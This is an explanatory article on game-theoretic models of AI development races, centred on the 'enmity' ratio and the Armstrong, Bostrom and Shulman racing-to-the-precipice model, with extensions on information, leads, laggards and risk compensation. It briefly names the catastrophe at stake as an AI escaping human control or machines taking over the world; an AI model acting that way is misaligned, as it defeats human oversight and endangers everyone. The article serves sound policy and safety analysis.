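# Enmity in AI races: how the cost of a rival's victory leads states and companies to accept catastrophic risk

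## How a rival's victory becomes a reason to accept risk

In an AI race, states or companies compete to be the first to build a much more powerful kind of artificial intelligence. The goal is usually AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, and that its builders can reduce the danger through testing and other precautions. These take time, so a competitor that takes them may come second.

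The danger a competitor will accept to finish first depends partly on how much it minds losing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) called this *enmity* and measured it with a number, e. A competitor with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 would find a rival's success as bad as the catastrophe it is risking. A company can have enmity in this sense without hating the people at a rival company, because it could still lose its market to them.

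### Three outcomes and one ratio

A race in these models can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. The labels are those of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who use game theory to ask when two rival states would each want to pause work on superintelligence. In a safe loss the rival builds the AI and nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe ruins winner and loser alike. Most models assume that a competitor likes its own safe win best, a rival's safe win less, and catastrophe least. Enmity measures where the middle outcome lies between the other two:

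e = (value of winning − value of a rival's win) / (value of winning − value of catastrophe)

The ratio e is the highest probability of catastrophe that a competitor would accept to prevent a certain and safe victory by its rival. Suppose a competitor knows that its rival is about to win safely. It can still win first by skipping precautions, but then a catastrophe follows with probability p. Skipping precautions is worth (1 − p) times the value of winning plus p times the value of catastrophe. Holding back is worth the value of the rival's win. The two are equal when p equals e.

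*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats losing as exactly as bad as winning is good and calls it plausible that catastrophe is 99 times worse. A state with these preferences could value winning at 1, a rival's win at −1 and catastrophe at −99, which makes e 2/100, or 0.02. Although the state dreads defeat, it would refuse a 3% risk of catastrophe to avoid it. If it valued catastrophe at −3 instead, e would be 2/4, or 0.5, and the state would accept a risk of up to 50%, even though its feelings about the rival were the same.

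A fourth possible outcome is that nobody builds the AI. If that outcome counts as 0, the state that rates catastrophe at −99 would accept only a 1% risk to build the AI when the alternative is that nobody does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same threshold. When the alternative is a rival's safe win, the state would accept twice that risk, or 2%.

The true value of e depends on numbers nobody can look up. One reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future or might personally escape death from old age. Raising the value of winning from 1 to 99 in the first example increases e from 0.02 to about 0.5. The reader added, however, that a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the loser, and that much of what the loser values would survive. If a rival's win is worth 97 on that scale, e falls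 to 0.01, because a huge prize creates enmity only to the extent that the loser goes without it.

Papers measure payoffs from different zero points, and the ratio makes their models comparable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology and measures every outcome as a loss relative to winning.

| Model | Safe win | Rival's safe win | Catastrophe | Enmity |
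|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | e |
| Stafford and colleagues | 0 | −e | −1 | e |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W | −C | W / (1 + C) |

In the last row, W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of catastrophe measured in safe wins. When W is 1, e is 0.5 if C is 1 and 0.1 if C is 9. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If W is 1 and a state puts C above about 5.7, it would refuse that risk even if it would otherwise certainly lose to a rival that won safely.

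The value of e can exceed 1, which would mean that a competitor prefers catastrophe to its rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case aside. Stafford and colleagues assume that e stays below 1, because the leaders of two hostile states might both prefer a world under the other's hegemony to mutual annihilation in a nuclear war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model in which defeat is as bad as catastrophe, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than by machines.

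### What makes losing costly

Several different things can lie behind the same e:

- Lost profit: the first company can lock in customers and take scarce hardware, data and talent, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out.
- Lost status: Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote in Time in 2023 that researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune" may care far more than the public whether Meta beats Microsoft.
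- Fear of domination: Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said in Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) that either the United States or China will be "the dominant player".
- Opposed values: the US senator Ted Cruz warned, in a Senate Commerce Committee statement, of regimes that use AI "to control rather than to liberate".

Some writers on domination go further and leave catastrophe out of the competitor's calculations. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". This is a pure case of relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. Any precaution that slows the state down then counts only as a loss. The ratio e instead describes a competitor that fears both its rival and the catastrophe.

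### Disliking a rival's victory and distrusting its care

The definition of e assumes that the rival's AI will be safe. Competitors seldom believe that. Let q be the probability that the rival, if it wins, causes the catastrophe itself. On the scale where winning is 1 and catastrophe is 0, holding back is now worth (1 − e)(1 − q), and the highest acceptable risk becomes

1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)

If e is 0.3 and q is 0.1, this comes to 0.37. If e is 0, it comes to q, so a competitor that would be perfectly happy to see its rival succeed will still run any risk smaller than the one it expects the rival to run. People often confuse enmity, which is a dislike of the rival's victory even when all goes well, with distrust, which is a belief that all will not go well.

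Distrust can easily have a stronger effect than hostility on anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously. The state with an e of 0.02 accepts a 2% risk against a safe rival. Against a rival it thinks 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, it accepts nearly 12%, and almost all of the increase comes from distrust.

In the Time article, Grace compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all cross by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Bob presumably reasons the same way. Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model, in which a state may deploy early partly to stop the other from deploying recklessly.

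Askell and colleagues note that a company could release a system it considers worse than no system at all, provided it thinks the rival's would be worse still. In the earlier example, the company values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at −1, a catastrophe at −99 and nothing being built at 0. Its own system, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, is then worth −4 to it, and a rival's, with a 10% chance, is worth −10.8. The company therefore releases its own system, although it would prefer that neither were built.

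The two motives also call for different remedies. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace describes a conversation in which friends who favor racing argue first that the other side will have done less safety research, and then that its values are probably worse. Grace doubts the point about values, since any humans with a safe and powerful AI might have a similar chance at a good future. A competitor can reduce the safety risk from a rival by giving its safety research away. In one of Grace's models, a player does best to put everything into safety while the opponent puts everything into speed, because half of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent. This result depends heavily on the carryover and would fail if rivals ignored each other's research.

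Political argument tends to blur these distinctions. When Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk about machines taking over the world, Musk said it was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years, GovTech reported, and Cruz judged the risk worth taking to beat China. If the alternative is a safe Chinese victory, that judgment implies an e of at least 0.1. Cruz's language in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* suggests a value nearer 1. But his best-known line on the subject, about preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones, compares two catastrophes. That preference makes sense if the Chinese robots are coming anyway, which is an argument from distrust, or if American killer robots would spare Americans, in which case the catastrophe would not be shared.

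In *Embodied AI*, a Hudson Institute paper, Sobolik argues that robots are unlikely to destroy humanity and that a hostile regime is far more likely to use its AI advantage for theft, sabotage and spying. This compares only the likelihood of the dangers. Whether a small probability of catastrophe is small enough to accept also depends on e, and so on how much worse the end of humanity would be than sabotage.

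An observer also cannot infer e from the fact that somebody is racing. The competitor may hate to lose, expect its rival to be reckless, or underrate the danger of its own system. It may also be mistaken about its interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are hurrying does not show that hurrying is wise.

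### Harm to outsiders

States and companies would take too much risk even without rivals, because much of the harm would fall on other people. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races, describes "private benefits and broadly distributed risks". Stafford and colleagues include the citizens of neutral countries among these people, and Askell and colleagues add future generations, who cannot penalize a company.

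Suppose a company with no competitors gains 1 if its AI works and loses 3 if the AI causes a catastrophe, because bankruptcy caps what it can pay. It will accept a risk of up to 25%. Someone who put the full loss at 99 would accept at most 1%. The gap comes from the cap on the company's losses, so reducing enmity would not close it.

In a real race, indifference to outsiders and hostility to a rival can both raise e. A competitor calculates e from its own values, so if it ignores the losses of strangers, it rates catastrophe as less bad and e rises. In the first example, this could change the value of catastrophe from −99 to −3 and raise e from 0.02 to 0.5. Ignoring others' losses remains a problem even when competitors count their own in full. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each lose D in a catastrophe. Each considers only its own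 loss, although society loses 2D, so both deploy too early.

### Nash equilibrium and the race to the bottom

The discussion so far has held the rival's behavior fixed, but in a race the rival is choosing too. In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would end up alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and competitors can be stuck in one that all of them would gladly leave together.

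Armstrong and colleagues describe how AI teams could fall into a race to the bottom, in which each team cuts its precautions a little, the others respond by cutting theirs, and so on. Askell and colleagues describe the same process among companies. One firm spends less on safety and moves up in the expected ranking, so the others cut their own safety spending to regain their places. The firms end up ranked roughly as they were before, but with more dangerous products. They suggest that drug companies, which also gain from being early, mostly avoid this because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

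The formula for acceptable risk shows how even slight enmity can lead both competitors to abandon all precautions. Suppose that skill doesn't matter and whoever runs the larger risk always wins. A competitor whose rival runs risk q gains by running slightly more, as long as its limit, 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q), is above q. If e is above zero, this holds for every q below 1. Each competitor therefore keeps raising its risk above the other's until neither takes any precautions, whether e is 0.02 or 0.5. An e of 0.02 holds the limit down to 0.02 only when the rival runs no risk. If e is exactly zero, the limit equals q, and neither competitor has a reason to be the first to cut precautions.

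Real competitors also differ in capability, meaning their ability to build the AI apart from any speed gained by cutting safety. Because of this difference, cutting safety only somewhat improves a competitor's chance of winning, and it adds danger in every case where that competitor would have won anyway. How far competitors cut safety depends on the balance between these two effects.

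## The racing-to-the-precipice model

In a 2013 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong and colleagues calculated how teams would strike this balance. *AI & Society* published the work in 2016, and many researchers have since extended or disputed it in their own models of AI races. The mathematics is simple enough to do by hand and gives the risk of catastrophe that a given level of enmity produces when each team responds to the others.

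### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. As before, a safe win is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

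μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Taking every precaution always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, a completely safe team with the highest possible capability only ties with the least capable team taking no precautions. If μ is 10, a team at the top of the range can be completely safe and still beat most reckless rivals. If μ is 0, as in the earlier case, skill doesn't matter and even slight enmity leads teams to drop all precautions.

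The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three conditions: when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; when each team knows only its own; and when every team knows every team's.

### When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly in the position of a team that does not know its own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

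Since the teams all have the same information, they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The probability of this is about ε/μ, however many teams there are.
- Overtaking turns a loss worth (1 − e)s into a win worth s, a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
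- The team's own AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which make up 1/n of the total, so the expected cost is ε/n.

At the equilibrium, the gain equals the cost. Setting se/μ equal to 1/n gives

s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when e = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. The risk falls to 33% at e = 0.75 and to zero at e = 0.5 or below. At e = 0.5, the teams would still rather win than lose, but the chance of overtaking their rival no longer makes up for the danger that cutting safety would add to their own victories. In general, with n teams, the risk disappears once e falls to μ/n.

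Teams keep some precautions even at high enmity because victory with a dangerous AI is worth little. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team that takes no precautions is competing for a world worth nothing. Such a team would often do better with a smaller chance of winning something valuable. In the formula, the gain from overtaking shrinks as s falls, so teams stop cutting safety before s reaches zero, unless μ is zero.

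The teams gain nothing from the added danger, because they all cut safety by the same amount and each still wins as often as before. When e is 1, each of the two teams can expect a payoff of 0.25, but each could expect 0.5 if both took full precautions.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it risks little by cutting safety. A strong team would probably have won anyway and has more to protect. Safety therefore rises with capability, and the equilibrium for a team with capability x is

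s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams, this simplifies to x/(1 + e). If e is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

The two-team result comes from the same balance of gain and loss. Suppose that safety rises by k for each point of capability. The gap between two teams' scores is then 1 − k times the gap between their capabilities, so cutting safety by ε lets a team with capability x overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. The probability that the rival falls in this range is ε/(μ(1 − k)), and overtaking it is worth kx × e. The loss is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, x/μ. Gain and loss are equal when ke = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e).

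The most capable team always wins here, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1). As long as μ is below en − e + 1, so that no team reaches complete safety, the risk of catastrophe is

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

With two teams and a μ of 1, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 56%, a reduction of only about a sixth. By contrast, halving enmity removed all the risk when the teams knew nothing. Even as e approaches zero, the risk does not fall below one third.

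The weakest teams cause this. A team with a capability of 0 has no realistic chance of winning, so it has nothing to protect, and the slightest enmity makes it abandon its precautions, which gives it a score of 0. A team with a capability of 0.6 must then keep its safety below 0.6 to stay ahead. It does so even if it hardly minds losing, because a reckless rival might win if it fell behind. The same limit applies to every team, so no team's safety exceeds its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so the average risk is at least one third.

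Under these conditions, a tiny advantage in score can decide the race. When e is 0.01, the strongest and weakest possible teams differ by a full point in capability but by less than 0.01 in score. A team with a capability of 0.6 would fall behind every possible rival if it raised its safety by just 0.01. A small cut in safety lets it overtake many more rivals than it would at high enmity, which makes up for how little it gains from overtaking each one. When e is exactly zero, teams gain nothing from overtaking a rival, so the danger disappears.

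### When everyone knows everyone's capability

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the two strongest teams. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when

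s = Δ / e

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the margin is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, present a more general model of two competing states that includes this result as a limiting case. In their model, the runner-up's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e when the margin is smaller than e. If e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the runner-up chooses 0.2. The leader's AI then has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. To win, the runner-up would have to accept a risk above 80%, but 80% is the most it will accept according to the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q), when q is 0.6. The leader takes so few precautions because the runner-up might build an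 AI, even though it never does.

Averaged over all possible margins, the risk of catastrophe is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

when μ is below e. When μ is e or more, there is a further term to add, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ). For two teams and a μ of 1, the whole expression simplifies to e − e²/3.

The risks for two teams with a μ of 1 are as follows:

| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
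|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Just above 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column until it reaches zero, but how much a given reduction helps depends heavily on what the teams know.

### Skill, information and the number of teams

The risk also falls as μ rises, because taking risks does less to make up for a lack of skill when skill varies widely. With two teams and an e of 1, doubling μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50% to zero if the teams know no one's capability, from 67% to 33% if each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends mainly on the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

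Their most surprising result is that knowledge can be dangerous. Teams are never safer than when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability (public information) can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues write that public information can be safer when both μ and e are low, but their formulas imply that it is safer whenever μ is below e and e is below 1.

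At high μ, public information becomes more dangerous than private information. With two teams, an e of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is about 10% if every team's capability is public and only 1.3% if each team knows just its own. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous AI wins only if every team happens to be weak. A dangerous AI can win under public information if the two strongest teams are close in capability, which is much more likely.

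*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on LessWrong, offers another explanation for the danger of information. Because the highest score always wins, a team just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory with a tiny cut in safety, which the post pictures as a cliff in the payoffs. Uncertainty about capabilities smooths the cliff, so a small cut raises the chance of winning only slightly. One commenter, long puzzled by the information result, preferred this explanation but doubted that such cliffs are common in reality, where nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. The cliff doesn't explain every case, since at an e of 0.5 and a μ of 1, teams that know everything face a sharper cliff than teams that know only their own capability, yet run a lower risk.

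More teams usually mean more danger. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60% when the teams have no information about capabilities, and from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so cutting safety spoils fewer of its wins. In the no-information case, the gain from cutting safety doesn't shrink as much.

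When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because a larger field is less likely to consist only of weak teams. At an e of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At the same e but a μ of 1, the risk rises with more teams, as usual, from 56% with two to 72% with five. Armstrong and colleagues state that extra teams certainly increase the risk when μ is low, but by their own formula, three teams are safer than two even then if e is below 1/7. As e approaches zero at a μ of 1, the risk is 33% with two teams and 25% with three.

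Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually more useful than splitting them up. Splitting would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### Testing the assumptions

**Teams choose once.** Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual process in which teams respond to each other's cuts to safety, but they calculate only the end point. A team in the model cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its recklessness, and it cannot add precautions later if its own system begins to look dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead describes a race with many rounds, in which a team that ignores safety may be caught and lose all its benefit.

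The information result is particularly sensitive to this change. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. Ignorance may be safest when teams choose only once, but it hinders teams that are trying to restrain each other over time.

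**The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity.** If enmity differs between two teams whose capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. A leader that would hate to lose can still be completely safe if the runner-up's enmity is 0.2. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, even if it hardly minds who wins.

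Average enmity can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the same conclusion with a model in which competitors value victory differently. They all end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that most wants to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let competitors differ in how much they mind disaster, and assume that autocracies mind it less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

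The model counts only the winner's safety, which makes sense if nothing dangerous happens until a team completes the AI. But a team that eventually loses may have tested dangerous systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions account for up to half of overall safety. If the higher score still always wins, neither of two teams knows its capability, and μ is 1, their formula gives a risk of 75% when enmity (e) is 1 and 25% when it is 0.5, compared with 50% and zero in the original model. The risk is higher because a cut in safety adds only half as much danger to a team's own victory. The cut also adds danger to the rival's victory, but the team cares less about that.

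In Polborn's model, every competitor deploys its technology, and the most reckless one determines the risk for all. If only one competitor holds back, it lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which every competitor abandons all restraint, though there are often others.

Polborn also reaches a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. A lone developer would be more careful than competitors, but two competitors are more dangerous than any other number when the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more of them. Gan's model, in which every company's work adds to the danger, gives the opposite result. If the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies, each company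 races harder when there are more of them, partly because it takes account of a smaller share of the danger it adds. Whether fewer teams are safer thus depends on how the danger arises as well as on how much the teams know.

**The model assumes that safety always slows a team down.** All the results depend on this assumption, since a team that could be safer without falling behind would have no reason to neglect safety. In *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that the trade-off is so strict. Customers may prefer companies they trust, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. Another participant replied that such incentives work without intervention, and that attention should go to the cases where they are missing. The model can accommodate both views if s refers only to precautions that slow a team down, such as months of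 extra testing.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies regularly published their capabilities results but still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to the model's predictions. They attribute this to uncertainty about who will win. Their observation is weak evidence against the model, because the model predicts some safety in most races, and we cannot tell from a company's safety spending how much more it would have spent without rivals.

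The model also assumes that everyone can achieve complete safety by making the same fixed sacrifice. The zeros in the table depend on this assumption. If even the best precautions left a 20% chance of catastrophe, reducing enmity could not bring the risk below 20% once somebody built the AI.

**Catastrophe is the worst outcome, and equally bad for everyone.** The model can represent a catastrophe far worse than defeat only with a low e. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the model to study a pledge by AI companies to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits to good causes. They note that the disaster need not be the end of humanity, provided it is equally bad for all the companies, as it might be if it led to a complete ban on the technology.

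Armstrong and colleagues set aside values of e above 1, whose effect would depend on what the teams know. With no information, two teams and a μ of 1, raising e from 1 to 2 would increase the risk from 50% to 75%. With public information, it would change nothing, because a runner-up within reach of the leader already gives up all its precautions at an e of 1. With e above 1, a losing team might prefer catastrophe to its rival's victory, but it couldn't cause one, because only the winner's AI can.

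## How the gap between rivals changes the effect of enmity

If rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader in the original model can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the maximum is 0.4 when e is 0.5 and 0.8 when e is 0.25. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while e stays at 0.5 also raises the maximum to 0.8. A country that wants to build AI safely could therefore try to extend its lead instead of trying to make defeat less harmful, and some prominent people in American AI recommend this.

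### A lead as a margin for safety

In *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that if the United States led China by only two months, it would rush toward systems far smarter than people with no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, he argues, it could use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment.

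Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave similar figures in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that a country two years ahead might spend six months on safety. If the United States and China were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. The first worry is distrust and the second is enmity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends securing a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that in a closer race, companies would release models without prudent precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate.

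The actual lead is smaller. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Reports disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it, while in November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A seven-month lead is too short to provide that time, which may be why the essay also calls for companies and governments to slow down together.

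*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the American lead over China in AI. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company could do research nearly twice as fast as its Chinese counterpart if both had equally capable models, so it could give up some of its lead and win it back. But Parrack warns that any lead is illusory if China can steal the models or copy the methods used to build them.

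Even a secure national lead might not make anyone more careful, because an American company's closest rival may be another American company. Amodei argues in the ChinaTalk interview that a law can bind all the Western companies at once, but nothing similar can bind both the United States and China. If so, a lead over China allows more caution only if the government passes such a law or the companies find another way to restrain each other.

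The effect of a lead also depends on how a country gains it. In the original model, countries get their capability by chance, so a lead requires no sacrifice, but a real country may have to hurry to gain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Amodei acknowledges this problem, and sees export controls that hold China back as a way to avoid some of it.

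### Why a laggard may gamble

In the original model, the runner-up never overtakes the leader when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result by letting the race unfold over time. Two states start with different amounts of knowledge about a technology and may learn more in each period, partly by chance. Each state also decides every period whether to deploy the technology or wait.

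Knowledge comes in three levels. At the lower two, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a large risk of catastrophe. A state at the second level can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less dangerous but also less likely to win. A deployment may also fail, and then the race continues. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely, and it wins if its rival has not also reached that level.

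Suppose a laggard (the state that is behind) is at the first level and the leader is at the second. In line with one of the paper's examples, deploying the laggard's technology would bring victory 3% of the time and catastrophe 11% of the time, so 79% (11 out of 14) of the deployments that settle the race end in catastrophe. The laggard will probably lose if it waits, so it accepts these odds if its enmity, e, is above about 0.79. Otherwise, it holds back and hopes to catch up.

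If it does catch up, it can build something just as powerful with only a 1% risk of catastrophe, and it has an even chance of winning. It no longer needs to gamble. If each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period, the model gives these probabilities that the race will eventually end in catastrophe:

| Enmity | One state behind | States level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
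| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

When enmity (e) is 0.1, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. When e is 0.5, only the leader deploys while its rival is behind, and the leader uses the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy. The race then tends to end sooner, which slightly lowers the chance that either state masters the technology before it ends, so the risk rises a little. When e is 0.9, catching up cuts the risk by more than 34 percentage points, because the laggard is desperate while behind but becomes fairly careful once it draws level.

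A laggard is dangerous in this way only if it is both hostile and capable. Stafford and colleagues show that its decision depends on e multiplied by the probability that its technology would settle the race. They compare the states to runners, where those far behind give up and those who are level may not want to risk getting caught cheating, but one slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a laboratory race also took more risks when they were behind.

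The pattern still holds with more than two states, and when a catastrophe hurts only the state that causes it. It also holds under similar conditions when no level of knowledge is completely safe. However, the model often has several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues always report the least dangerous one. Real states might settle on a worse one. The model also leaves out spending more to learn faster, which is one of the main things that rivals do in a race.

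### When safer technology invites bolder use

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly, an effect known as risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues show that it can cancel or even reverse the benefit of safety research. In one of their examples, a state at the second level can deploy a weaker version of the technology with a 5% risk of catastrophe. Now suppose that researchers reduce the risk of each state's most powerful version from 22% to 16%. If one state starts out behind, the overall probability of catastrophe changes as follows:

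| Enmity | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 17% |

At the lower enmity, a 22% risk deters both states from deploying their most powerful versions. Neither deploys anything while one is behind, and if it catches up, both deploy the weaker version. When the risk falls to 16%, both deploy their most powerful versions right away, and the overall risk more than quadruples. At the higher enmity, both states already do this at a 22% risk, so lowering the risk to 16% makes them safer.

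Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. But at any given level of technical safety, raising e increases the overall risk or leaves it unchanged.

The result complicates Grace's suggestion that a competitor can protect itself by giving its safety research away. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their work until it makes the most powerful systems much safer. Researchers could also improve the weaker versions, so that states have less reason to use the powerful ones. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back from using because they fear horrific mistakes. A small safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough when they were not. In reality, states can choose among many versions of a technology,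 so their behavior would probably change less abruptly.

### How surely a small advantage wins

In the original model, the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that the chance of victory follows a logistic curve:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here, d is the state's lead in score and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original two-team model.

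Decisiveness matters most when states are close. In the original model, two states that know they are equally capable take no precautions at all, since Δ is zero. In a less decisive race, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by only εm/4. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is ε × mse/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its AI is now more dangerous. The two are equal when

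s = 2 / (me)

with the usual maximum of 1. If e is 0.5 and m is 10, both states choose a safety level of 0.4, which a leader in the original model could afford only with a lead of 0.2. If m is 4 or less, they take every precaution, despite being level.

When neither state knows its own capability, the equilibrium is

s = μ / (2eD)

D is the probability that a state's capability still falls between 0 and μ after luck has raised or lowered it. In a perfectly decisive race, D is 1 and the formula matches the original one for two teams. More luck makes D smaller and the states safer. When e and μ are both 1, the risk of catastrophe is 50% in a perfectly decisive race, 42% when m is 10, 31% when m is 5 and zero when m is 2.

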